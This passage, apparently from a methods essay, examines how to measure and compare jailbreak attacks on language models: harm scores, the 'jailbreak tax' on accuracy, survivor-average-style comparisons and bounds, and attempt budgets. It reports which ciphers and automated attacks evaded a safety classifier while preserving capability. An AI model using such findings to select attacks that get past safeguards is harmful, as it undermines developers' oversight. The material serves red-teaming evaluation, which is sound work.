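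Each point on a measured curve has sampling error, so two curves may cross by chance. Nitsure and colleagues point out that strict dominance is hard to establish from a limited sample because it has to hold at every level, so they measure how far the curves depart from dominance instead. A simpler check is to bootstrap the queries and draw a confidence band around the difference between the curves.

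### What one average hides

All-query mean harm can hide rare but severe results. Suppose a method T gets a harm score of 0.43 on 90 queries and 0.93 on the other 10. Its all-query mean is 0.48, the same as A's, but A never scores above 0.80. If the highest scores stand for working instructions for a serious attack, T may be the more dangerous method. The curves show that 10% of T's responses score at least 0.90 and none of A's do.

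Nitsure and colleagues found that mean win rate, a common summary of how often a model beats the others, can miss poor results in the tail. In a comparison of how well models follow instructions, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last by measures that use the whole distribution of scores.

One such measure, the tail average, is the mean score of the most harmful responses, taken as a fixed share of all responses. Over the 10 most harmful responses in 100, it would be 0.80 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.93 for T. Like conditional mean harm, it leaves out most of the low scores, but it covers the same number of queries for every method, so an extra success can raise it or leave it unchanged but can't lower it. Its weakness is that it depends on few responses. If the judge overrates one response by 0.5, a tail average over 10 queries can rise by as much as 0.05.

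The other objection is that the average mixes how often an attack works with how much harm it does when it works. Dimino and colleagues' results include an example, although it compares models rather than attacks. After five rounds of attack, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B had almost equal risk-adjusted scores, −0.271 and −0.266, but the attack success rates were 80.1% and 95.9%. If every failed attack met a unanimous refusal, which scores 0, the disclosures from successful attacks averaged −0.34 for Qwen and −0.28 for Nemotron. Qwen's disclosures would then be less frequent but more serious. The published averages can't confirm this, because safe alternatives and split votes also affect them.

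Both objections justify publishing more than one figure, but not dropping the failed attacks. A study can report the all-query difference with its interval, the curve for each method, and the components with their counts. In the example, the counts would show that A's higher conditional mean is based on 40 fewer queries than B's. Publishing the individual scores as well would let others compare the methods on the queries where both succeed.

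Storing the parts of a composite score separately also helps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* rates how far each response legitimises a harmful act and how far it enables one, then applies separate rules to decide whether the response counts as a violation. Its developers can therefore change the threshold for a violation without changing the instructions for rating responses.

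## When a refused query has no score: the jailbreak tax

A refusal can score 0 for harm, but a refusal to solve a maths problem is neither right nor wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate, so they averaged accuracy only over the questions the model answered. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

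### Why leave out the refusals

Nikolić and colleagues measure accuracy only on the questions the model answers, to keep answer quality separate from attack strength. Suppose one attack gets a model to answer 30 of 100 questions, 27 of them correctly, and a second gets it to answer 90, also with 27 correct. If refusals count as wrong answers, both attacks score 27%. Among the answered questions, accuracy is 90% for the first attack and 30% for the second.

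This difference matters to an attacker. Anyone can recognise a refusal and try again, but a person who needs a model's help to make a weapon probably can't tell correct instructions from plausible wrong ones. If only 30% of the answers are right, most would mislead the attacker. It also matters to developers, because the attack with 90% accuracy would become much more dangerous if someone found a way to make it work more often.

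Refusals also give no information about whether a jailbreak impairs a model's reasoning. If an attack buries a question in a long story, the model may lose track of the question, but this can be observed only when the model attempts an answer. Counting refusals as errors would make an attack that fails to get an answer look like one that impairs the model's reasoning.

### Measuring the tax

Harmful answers are hard to check, since testing bomb instructions, for example, would mean following them. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. In some runs, they used the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, to tell the model not to answer questions about maths or biology. In others, they trained the model on thousands of examples of such refusals. They also rewrote maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's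 own safety training would make it refuse.

These measures worked to varying degrees. With the system prompt, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B refused only 69.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems.

The researchers then tried eight attacks across five benchmarks. One attack added a contrary instruction to the system prompt, and another retrained the model to answer. The other six used long lists of example answers, translation, automated searches for wording, or a second language model that rewrote the prompt.

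For each question, let S be 1 if the model answers under attack and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be 1 if that answer is correct, and let C_0 be 1 if the original model, before anyone made it refuse, answers correctly. The study's four quantities are then

JailSucc = P(S=1)

JailUtil = P(C=1 | S=1)

BaseUtil = P(C_0=1)

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

JailSucc is a success rate that counts any answer, right or wrong. JTax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. If the original model gets 90% of questions right and the answers under attack are right 45% of the time, JTax is 50%.

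A preprint of the paper defines success on a maths question differently, as a numerically correct answer in the required format. The results can't be based on that definition, because JailUtil would then be 100% for every attack and no attack could have a positive tax. The results fit the formula, which counts anything other than a refusal as a success.

The format requirement could still affect the jailbreak tax. If an answer in the wrong format counts as a failed attack, JailUtil excludes garbled answers instead of counting them as errors, and the tax understates how much the attack impairs the model.

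The tax varied widely between attacks. On GSM8K, with Llama 3.1 70B under the system prompt, PAIR reduced accuracy by 91% relative to the original, close to the study's largest loss of 92%. This happened even though the researchers had told the model that rewrites PAIR's prompts to leave the question unchanged. The contrary instruction in the system prompt did not reduce accuracy, and retraining and the long lists of examples reduced it only a little. Some attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes, and an average that counted refusals as errors would have obscured those differences.

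On the hardest problems in MATH, a more difficult benchmark, accuracy fell by more than 80% of its original value under PAIR and by more than 40% under two other attacks. But the jailbreak tax didn't rise steadily with difficulty, and for some attacks it was highest on GSM8K. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy on the rewritten problems.

The biology questions leave less room for a large tax. They come from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and each has four answer options. A model that only guessed would get about 25% right, so an attack that reduced Llama 3.1 70B to guessing would lower its accuracy from 79.2% to 25%, a tax of 68%.

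### A baseline on different questions

The formula for the tax is flawed because BaseUtil covers all the questions, while JailUtil covers only those that the model answered under attack. If the attack works mostly on easy questions, the formula compares accuracy on easy questions with accuracy on a mixture of easy and hard ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. The original model gets 100% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 90%. An attack gets answers to the easy questions only, and 95% of those answers are correct. The formula gives

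(0.90 − 0.95) / 0.90 = −5.6%

A negative tax means that the attack made the model more accurate, yet the model got every one of those 600 questions right without the attack and 5% of them wrong with it. The fair comparison uses the original model's accuracy on the same 600 questions:

(1.00 − 0.95) / 1.00 = 5%

The formula can also overstate the tax. If an attack got answers only to the hard questions and 75% were correct, it would have done no damage, but the formula would give a tax of (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.90, or 17%.

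To correct the formula, researchers can replace BaseUtil with a matched baseline:

matched BaseUtil = P(C_0=1 | S=1)

The matched baseline is the original model's accuracy on the questions that the attack got answered. It needs no new runs if the researchers recorded whether the original model got each question right. The original model was not instructed or trained to refuse these questions, so the matched tax covers questions that it answers both with and without the attack. The equivalent in medical statistics is the survivor average causal effect, which is the effect of treatment on patients who would survive under either treatment.

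A matched baseline corrects the tax for one attack, but it doesn't make two attacks comparable. Suppose a second attack gets answers to all 1,000 questions, with 97% correct on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 82.2%, so its tax is (0.90 − 0.822) / 0.90, or 8.7%. The original attack has a matched tax of only 5%, even though the second attack is more accurate on the 600 questions that both attacks get answered. The two taxes are calculated over different sets of questions, as conditional mean harm scores are.

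### How large the error can be

The success rate limits how far a conditional accuracy can be from the accuracy over all questions. Let p be the success rate, M_1 the accuracy on the questions that the attack got answered, M_0 the accuracy on the rest, and M the accuracy on all of them. As with harm scores, M is the weighted average p·M_1 + (1 − p)·M_0, so

M_1 − M = (1 − p)·(M_1 − M_0)

Both accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the gap between M_1 and M is at most 1 − p. In the example, p is 0.6, so the limit is 0.40. The actual gap for the original model is 0.4 × (1.00 − 0.75) = 0.10, the difference between its 100% on the easy questions and its 90% overall.

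The limit applies to both the original model's accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the original model, it limits the error from using the wrong baseline, and researchers can remove that error by matching. For the model under attack, M_0 is the accuracy it would have had on the questions it refused. Nobody observes that accuracy, so 1 − p limits how far JailUtil could be from the accuracy of an attack that worked every time.

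The gap is small for some of the findings by Nikolić and colleagues but could be large for others. Two of the attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded on more than 99% of the problems, so their gap is below one percentage point. The attack that uses long lists of examples succeeded on under 20% of the WMDP questions with Llama 3.1 70B, so its gap could be 80 points or more.

The published baseline can narrow the range for the matched baseline further. The matched baseline has a maximum of BaseUtil / p, capped at 100%, if the original model got as many of the unanswered questions wrong as possible. It has a minimum of (BaseUtil − (1 − p)) / p, or 0 if that is negative, if the original model got as many of them right as possible.

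| Finding | BaseUtil | Success rate used | Possible matched baseline | Possible matched tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rewritten problems: tax of 26% | 56.5% | 99% | 56% to 57% | 25% to 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR on GSM8K: tax of 91% | 93.9% | 20% | 70% to 100% | 88% to 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, long lists of examples on WMDP: tax near 0 | 79.2% | 20% | 0% to 100% | anything up to 21% |

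Nikolić and colleagues report 26% as the largest tax on Claude 3.5 Haiku but don't say which attack caused it, so pairing it with a 99% success rate in the first row of the table is an assumption. Most attacks on GSM8K succeeded less than half the time, so 20% for PAIR is a deliberately pessimistic guess. The last row uses 0 where the reported value is "near 0".

PAIR's large tax on GSM8K is credible despite its low success rate, because the original model got almost every problem right and would have a high baseline on nearly any selection of them. The evidence from WMDP is much weaker. If the attack mainly got answers to questions the original model tended to get right, it could have removed up to 21% of the model's accuracy on those questions without this showing in the published tax. For both attacks, the data don't show how accurate the model would have been on the questions it refused.

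The baseline for Claude 3.5 Haiku is also unclear. The preprint reports that the model had 56.5% accuracy on a harmless version of the rewritten problems, which mentions unicorns and potions instead of bombs. But it also reports that the researchers kept only the problems whose harmless version the model solved, which would put the baseline near 100%. A baseline of 100% would be the same on every subset of the problems, so the mismatch would disappear.

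But that kind of filter can distort the tax in another way. If the model solved some of the harmless problems by luck, it would probably get fewer right on a second try even without an attack, and the formula would count that drop as part of the tax.

### Counting every question

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the tax without conditioning on success. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguise text with a code or cipher, to harmless questions from five biology and science benchmarks. They tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time at maximum reasoning effort.

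Their measure is

relative degradation = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak) / (accuracy without it)

Both accuracies are the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions in the whole benchmark, which removes the mismatch in the 2025 formula. The study describes no separate label for refusals, so a question the model refuses or fails to answer counts as wrong.

A model should rarely refuse harmless questions that are asked plainly, but a jailbreak can make a harmless question look like an attack and so cause a refusal. Nikolić and colleagues conditioned on success so that these refusals would not count as lost ability.

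Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting the model with each jailbreak, such as asking it to decode the text first, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak, so picking the best of ten raises both scores being compared.

The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The accuracies below are averages over the 28 jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: plain | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 (max): plain | Opus 4.6 (max): jailbroken | Loss |
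|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (lab protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (gene cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

CloningScenarios accounts for almost two-thirds of Opus 4.6's 7.7% average loss, which would be 3.5% without that benchmark. The plain scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions. One answer would then move a score by 3 points, so the 25% loss is quite uncertain.

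Multiple-choice questions also make the losses look smaller than they would be on open-ended tasks. In some of the prompts, the answer options are in plain text, so a model that never decoded the question can still guess. On WMDP, Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its total accuracy, but 47% of its accuracy above the 25% it could get by guessing.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tax shrinks as models become more capable, whereas Nikolić and colleagues found that it stayed similarly high for most attacks across Llama 3.1 models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The measures' different denominators may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a weak model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. When the questions are written in a cipher, it can read only half of them. It answers 90% of those correctly and doesn't answer the rest. Its JTax is 0 because JTax excludes unanswered questions,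 while its relative degradation is 50%.

The weaker Claude models often failed to read the ciphers. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The two studies also used different models and mostly different attacks, so the denominator is only one possible explanation for their different results.

### Separating ability from success

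Zhu and colleagues measured separately whether each jailbreak gets past Anthropic's safeguards. They used each one to send 25 harmful biology prompts to the three models protected by a classifier, a separate model that screens conversations for dangerous content, and recorded how often the classifier failed to block the exchange. One automated attack evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Some elaborate ciphers evaded it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never evaded it.

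The design has the biggest advantage over conditioning when a jailbreak almost never gets through. Such a jailbreak would have few or no successes to average, so its JailUtil would be unreliable or undefined. Zhu and colleagues could still measure how much it impairs a model, and they could compare all 28 jailbreaks on the same questions. This helps a developer who wants to know how much worse the model would perform for an attacker if someone later found a way to get the jailbreak past the safeguards.

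However, the evasion rate counts exchanges that the classifier doesn't block, which could include ones where the model itself refused or wrote nonsense, so it isn't the same as a success rate.

The design also doesn't show whether the jailbreak succeeds on the same queries that the model still answers well. Suppose half of an attacker's queries ask for facts and half need reasoning, and a jailbroken model keeps all of its accuracy on the factual queries and 60% of it on the reasoning queries, or 80% on average. If the jailbreak gets past the safeguards on half of the queries, multiplying the two figures gives an estimate that the attacker gets 40% of the model's original ability. But the attacker actually gets 50% if the jailbreak works only on the factual queries, and 30% if it works only on the reasoning queries.

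The difference could be real, because jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it helps least.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by the rate at which it complies with requests in a separate dataset. Unlike the product of ASR and conditional mean harm, this estimate combines figures from separate datasets, so it is accurate only if the model answers the requests it complies with about as accurately as the WMDP questions.

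Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they also have to assume a jailbreak reduces accuracy as much on harmful questions as on harmless ones. Researchers could test this assumption with a model that doesn't refuse. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to such versions of their models, which would provide a baseline on harmful tasks and leave few refusals to exclude or count as errors.

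Zhu and colleagues used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.6 in a preliminary test of nine jailbreaks on 30 biology tasks that required an agent to search the web and delegate work. The jailbreaks lowered the agent's score by 40% on average, compared with about 11% for the ordinary Opus 4.6 on the five benchmarks when it ran without maximum effort.

Refusals probably don't explain a drop that large in a helpful-only model, but the figure has other problems. The researchers told the agent to work in cipher throughout, and it only partly complied. They also found that the automated attack that did so well on the benchmarks lowered the agent's score by overriding the task instructions. An attacker could probably adapt the attack to avoid this.

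## Comparing methods on queries where both succeed

All-query mean harm combines how often a method succeeds with how harmful its successes are. To compare severity separately, researchers can average each method's harm scores over the common successes, the queries on which both methods succeed. Both averages then cover the same queries, which removes the composition effect.

### Four groups of queries

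Any two methods divide a list of queries into four groups. In the 100-query example, the groups look like this:

| Group | Queries | A's mean harm | B's mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Only A succeeds | 0 | – | – |
| Only B succeeds | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neither succeeds | 0 | – | – |

The common-success difference is the average of B's score minus A's over the first group:

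E[Y_B − Y_A | S_A=1, S_B=1] = 0.85 − 0.80 = +0.05

Researchers can calculate a confidence interval from the paired differences, as they would for all queries, but with a sample of 60 queries instead of 100.

In Han's study of stereotyped answers, a rise of 6.8 points became a fall of 0.5 when the comparison included only items that both versions of the model answered.

### The medical problem behind the method

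Statisticians developed this kind of comparison for clinical trials that measure quality of life in patients who may die before it is measured. Comparing only the survivors has the same problem as comparing conditional means. Scoring death as 0 avoids this problem, but few questionnaires define a score for death, according to *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes*. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026) states that the comparison among survivors has no defined causal target until researchers refine the question.

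Principal stratification refines it by grouping patients according to whether they would survive under each treatment. In *A unified framework for bounding causal effects*, Chen, Cui and Yang (2024) name the four groups, or principal strata, as follows. In the last column, method B is the treatment and method A is the alternative.

| Group | With treatment | Without treatment | In red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
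| Always-survivors | Survive | Survive | Both succeed |
| Protected | Survive | Die | Only B succeeds |
| Harmed | Die | Survive | Only A succeeds |
| Doomed | Die | Die | Neither succeeds |

A patient belongs to the same group whichever treatment they get, so group membership works like age at the start of the trial, which the treatment can't change. Comparing treated and untreated patients within one group is therefore fair. Only the always-survivors have a quality of life under both treatments, and the average effect on them is the survivor average causal effect, or SACE:

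SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1)=1, S(0)=1]

Y(1) is a patient's quality of life with the treatment, and S(1) is 1 if the patient would survive with it. Y(0) and S(0) are the same quantities without the treatment. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Wang, Zhou and Richardson, 2016) credits a 1986 paper by Robins with the idea of comparing quality of life only among patients who would survive either way. Frangakis and Rubin set out the general framework in 2002.

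Each patient gets only one treatment, so a treated survivor could be an always-survivor or a protected patient. García Meixide and Ríos Insua point out that a randomised trial gives the survival rate under each treatment but not the share of patients who would survive under both.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works through a trial of mechanical ventilation for patients with acute respiratory distress. Ventilators gave one group smaller breaths than the other, and the outcome was whether patients could breathe unaided by day 28.

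| | Smaller breaths | Traditional breaths |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 431 | 429 |
| Survivors | 322 (74.7%) | 277 (64.6%) |
| Survivors breathing unaided | 54 (16.8%) | 59 (21.3%) |

More patients survived with smaller breaths, but fewer of the survivors could breathe unaided. The textbook assumes monotonicity to find out what happened to the always-survivors. Here, this means that smaller breaths never killed anyone who would have survived with traditional ones. The harmed group is then empty, so everyone who survived with traditional breaths is an always-survivor. Always-survivors make up about 64.6% of all patients and 86% of those who survived with smaller breaths (64.6 / 74.7). The other 14% of those survivors are protected patients.

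The rate among always-survivors with smaller breaths would be 19.4% if no protected patient could breathe unaided and 3.7% if all of them could. The rate with traditional breaths was 21.3%, so the estimated effect on always-survivors is between −17.6 and −1.9 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to between −26.7 and +3.9 points, so the trial doesn't rule out zero effect.

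### Observing the groups in red teaming

Researchers who run both methods on every query can count the four groups directly and average the scores in each, without assuming monotonicity. Each attempt should start in a fresh conversation, so that the first can't affect the second.

The groups can still change from run to run. Target models usually choose their words partly at random, and many attacks also have random steps, so a method may succeed on a query once and fail the next time. Suppose two methods each have a 50% chance of success on every query. One run of each will put about a quarter of the queries in each group. Chance alone determines which queries only one method succeeds on, so those queries are not evidence that the methods have different strengths.

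Repeated runs can show how often each method succeeds on a query. Let p_A and p_B be these success rates, and let m_A and m_B be the average harm of each method's successes on that query. If the runs are independent, one run of each method will make the query a common success with probability p_A·p_B. Over a long list, the common-success difference from single runs approaches

(sum of p_A·p_B·(m_B − m_A)) / (sum of p_A·p_B)

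where both sums cover all the queries. Each query has the same weight in both methods' averages, so the randomness adds noise without giving either method an easier set of queries. More runs reduce the noise, but it takes many to establish that a method always succeeds on a query. Even with 10 successes in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 69%.

Even with repeated runs, researchers must decide when a query counts as one where both methods succeed. One possible rule requires each method to succeed at least once. If each method has a 10% chance of success per run on a query, that query will meet the rule 1% of the time with one run each and 77% of the time with 20 runs each, so the group of included queries grows as researchers do more runs. Requiring each method to succeed in more than half of its runs gives a more stable group, but it leaves out queries that a persistent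 attacker could get answered.

Selection can also bias the comparison within a single query. Suppose that in 10 runs on one query, A succeeds three times, scoring 0.8 each time. B succeeds seven times, scoring 0.9 three times and 0.5 four times. A's successes average 0.80 and B's average 0.67, although B produced more successes and the three most harmful responses. This is the same reversal as in the 100-query example, and it occurs even when the comparison includes only queries where both methods succeed. More runs would make the pattern clearer, but we still couldn't tell which of B's successes to compare with A's, because no run of B corresponds to a particular run of A. Averaging over all 10 runs, with failures as 0, gives 0.24 for A and 0.47 for B.

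### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing methods only on common successes changes the population the result applies to. *The estimands framework*, a primer on clinical-trial guidance, makes this point about the SACE, which redefines the population instead of the outcome. If B scored 0.75 instead of 0.85 on the easy queries, A would lead by 0.05 on common successes, but B would still lead over the full list, by 0.65 to 0.48. Both results are correct, but only the full-list result counts the 40 queries that B alone gets answered. A developer deciding which attack to defend against first would probably care more about that result.

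The comparison can also exclude some of the largest gaps between the two methods' scores. If the cut-off for success is 0.5, a query on which one method scores 1 and the other 0.45 doesn't count. On the queries that do count, both scores are between 0.5 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 0.5.

Adding methods makes the group smaller. Lee and Liu note that the always-selected group, their equivalent of the always-survivors, depends on which treatments researchers compare. There can't be more common successes than the weakest method has successes. In the results of Nguyen and colleagues for Llama 2 under the Qwen3 judge, five attacks had at least one success, and the weakest of these had exactly one. Those five attacks therefore share at most 1 success among the 50 requests, and all eight attacks share none because the other three never succeeded. Even if eight methods each succeed on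 60% of queries, all eight will succeed on only 1.7% of queries if their successes are unrelated.

Adding a third method can even reverse the comparison between two others. Suppose methods V and W both succeed on the same 50 queries. V scores 0.2 higher than W on 20 of them and 0.1 lower on the other 30, so V is ahead by 0.02 on average. If researchers then add a third method that fails on those 20 queries, and keep only the queries where all three succeed, W is ahead by 0.10, although neither V's nor W's responses have changed.

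Comparing each pair of methods on its own common successes uses more of the data, but the results may not produce a ranking. In this example, A, B and C are three new methods:

| Query | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | fail | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | fail |
| 3 | fail | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The only query where A and B both succeed is query 2, and A scores higher on it. For B and C, the only shared success is query 3, where B scores higher. For C and A, it is query 1, where C scores higher. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 0.3. All three methods never succeed on the same query, and if failures score 0, each has a mean of 0.5 over all queries.

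The cycle arises because each comparison uses a different set of queries. On any fixed set, the differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The small number of queries isn't the cause, since a list with 100 queries of each type would give the same cycle.

### Bounds from separately published results

Papers often report each method's success rate and average harm without listing which queries it succeeded on. Readers then face the same problem as the medical researchers, but they can still put limits on the common-success difference.

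In the 100-query example, B succeeds on everything, so the common successes must be A's 60 successes, and A averages 0.80 on them. Suppose the paper reports that 60 of B's scores were 0.85 and 40 were 0.50, but not which queries they came from. The reader can trim B's scores to the lowest 60 and then to the highest 60:

- The lowest 60 are the 40 scores of 0.50 and 20 of the scores of 0.85, which average 0.62.
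- The highest 60 are all 0.85.

Subtracting A's 0.80 gives bounds of −0.18 and +0.05 on the difference. The true difference is +0.05, the upper bound, because A fails on exactly the queries where B's answers are mildest. The reader can't know this, and the bounds allow either method to be ahead, so A's lead of 0.09 in conditional mean harm isn't enough to conclude that A is more harmful on the queries where both succeed.

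Lee popularised trimming bounds in 2009 with a study of how Job Corps, a US training programme, affected wages, which exist only for people with jobs. Zhang and Rubin had derived bounds for this kind of problem in 2003. According to Chen, Cui and Yang, some of those bounds required numerical optimisation.

The bounds are wider if the paper reports only B's average. B's 100 scores add up to 71. If every success scores between 0.5 and 1, the 40 queries that A fails on contribute between 20 and 40 of that total. The 60 queries where both succeed contribute the other 31 to 51, so B's average on them is between 0.52 and 0.85, and the difference is between −0.28 and +0.05.

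When success rates are far apart, bounds may be too wide to be useful. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 91.0% on the 39 or so tasks it didn't refuse without an attack, and 81.9% on the 220 or so it didn't refuse with the jailbreak template. Suppose the model accepted all of those 39 tasks with the template too. Its average on them could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because either extreme is compatible with an 81.9% overall average, depending on the scores for the other 181 or so tasks. The effect of the template on the 39 tasks could therefore be anywhere from −91 to +9 points.

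When neither method succeeds everywhere, the reader also needs to know how many common successes there are. If P_A and P_B are the two success rates, the share of common successes must satisfy

max(0, P_A + P_B − 1) ≤ share ≤ min(P_A, P_B)

Chen, Cui and Yang prove the equivalent result for always-survivors. If the two success rates sum to 100% or less, there may be no common successes. Monotonicity means that the stronger method succeeds wherever the weaker one does, so the share of common successes is at its upper limit. Lee's bounds rely on this assumption, while Zhang and Rubin also derived bounds without it.

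The assumption can give the wrong answer. Suppose B now fails on 10 easy and 10 hard queries, so it has 50 successes that score 0.85 and 30 that score 0.50. A is unchanged, with 60 successes that score 0.80, all on easy queries. The two methods have 50 common successes, and B is ahead on them by 0.05. A reader who knows only each method's own scores would get these bounds:

| Assumption | Common successes | Bounds on B minus A |
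|---|---|---|
| B succeeds wherever A does | 60 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| Successes are not negatively correlated | 48 to 60 | −0.17 to +0.05 |
| No assumption | 40 to 60 | −0.21 to +0.05 |

Monotonicity gives the narrowest bounds, but they wrongly put A ahead. The other two sets of bounds include the true value. The second row uses a weaker assumption that Wang and colleagues discuss, in which a success for one method doesn't make a success for the other less likely. The share of queries where both succeed is then at least P_A × P_B, or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

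Whether monotonicity is plausible depends on the methods. Wang and colleagues consider it reasonable in studies of smoking, which is widely believed to reduce survival. They consider it often questionable in randomised trials of acute diseases, because such a trial would typically be unethical if the researchers already believed that one treatment was better for survival. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* considers it plausible for telecare, which aims to improve well-being.

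In red teaming, monotonicity holds automatically if B makes all of A's attempts plus more, and a query counts as a success when any attempt succeeds. It is doubtful when the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, as translation and role-play do, and the best-of-37 results of Souly and colleagues suggest that such pairs are common.

Readers can also narrow the bounds by assuming that common successes are, on average, at least as harmful as the stronger method's other successes. In the original example, B's average on common successes would then be at least its overall average of 0.71, so the bounds would be −0.09 and +0.05. Chen, Cui and Yang discuss a stronger version of this assumption, called stochastic dominance, and warn that many researchers have not tested either stochastic dominance or monotonicity.

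Reporting results by query category is a safer way to narrow the bounds. If the paper reported easy and hard queries separately, the reader would see that A succeeded on every easy query and no hard one, and that B succeeded on everything. The common successes would therefore be the easy queries, and the difference would be exactly +0.05. Lee and Liu got a similar benefit from details about participants when they reanalysed Job Corps. Without those details, their bounds pointed to a positive effect on earnings, but it wasn't statistically significant. With them, the bounds implied that increasing training from 1.5 weeks to nine months raised log weekly earnings by at least 0.224, or about 25%, among people who would have had a job either way.

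### Two-part models

Some researchers use a two-part model to analyse outcomes that are often zero. The first part estimates the chance of a positive outcome, and the second estimates the size of the outcome when it is positive. For harm scores with failures set to 0, these correspond to the success rate and conditional mean harm. If the choice of method is the only predictor, the model estimates B's effect as +0.40 in the first part and −0.09 in the second.

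Even if researchers assign treatments at random and the model fits perfectly, the second part is the gap between the conditional means, so it includes the composition effect. In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth call this effect a selection term and show that the second part generally can't be read as an effect on severity. They cite Angrist's conclusion that the model "seems ill-suited for causal inference" without further assumptions.

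The first part of a two-part model doesn't have this problem, because the difference in success rates is a real effect of the method. Chen and Roth also consider two-part models reasonable for describing outcomes.

Adding query difficulty to the model would fix the second part in this example, because both methods would then be compared on easy queries. With real data, this works only if the added variables capture everything that links success to severity. Zehavi and Nevo propose a related approach for clinical trials, which matches each untreated survivor with a similar treated survivor. It assumes that among patients with the same recorded characteristics who would survive with treatment, quality of life with treatment is unrelated to whether they would also have survived without it. Red-teaming researchers don't need this assumption to match queries, because they can run both methods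 on the same query.

### Whether the common successes matter

Zehavi and Nevo summarise two objections to the SACE raised by critics including Robins. The first is that estimating it depends on assumptions that no data could disprove. This is much less of a problem in red teaming if researchers run both methods on every query, but it remains a problem for readers who have only each method's separate results.

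The second objection, that always-survivors may be an irregular group of little practical interest, also applies to red teaming. Common successes are the queries that two particular methods got one version of a model to answer, according to one judge, and an update to the model could change which queries qualify. They aren't a natural category like requests for malware, and developers can't design a safeguard specifically for them or tell whether a new query is one of them without testing it. Attackers don't have to restrict themselves to these queries either, since they can use B wherever A fails.

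Queries where both methods succeed are more useful for finding out why one method does more harm than the other. Chen and Roth give the example of job training, which could raise earnings by helping people find work or by improving their skills. In red teaming, a researcher might want to know whether role-play attacks produce vaguer answers than direct requests. Scores on queries where both methods get an answer are good evidence on this, though they don't show how vague the answers to other queries would be.

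Zehavi and Nevo also discuss conditional separable effects, a newer alternative to the SACE. This approach divides a medical treatment into two components, one that affects survival and one that affects the outcome. A future trial could test its assumptions by giving patients the components separately. A jailbreak might similarly have one part that stops the model from refusing and another that changes the quality of its answers. Zhu and colleagues came close to measuring the second part's effect alone when they applied jailbreaks to harmless questions.

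## Attacks that run out of budget: censored query counts

Researchers also compare methods by effort, usually the average number of attempts (inputs sent to the target model) a method needs to get a query answered. Studies limit the number of attempts, so a run that fails shows only that the query needs more attempts than the limit. Statisticians call such a count censored. Leaving failed runs out of the average makes a method that fails on hard queries look better than it is, as it does with harm scores.

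Suppose two new methods, A and B, each have a budget of 100 attempts per query. Both need 10 attempts on the easier half of the list. On the other half, A never succeeds within the budget and B needs 60 attempts.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average attempts, successes only | 10 | 35 |
| Average attempts, failures counted as 100 | 55 | 35 |

On the first average, A looks more than three times as efficient as B, but it is not faster than B on any query. If B stopped after 50 attempts, its average over successes would fall from 35 to 10, matching A's, and its success rate would halve.

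The 55 is the number of attempts A used per query, failures included. It is too low as an estimate of how many attempts A needs, because the failed runs would have needed more than 100. Readers can calculate it from published figures if they know the budget K:

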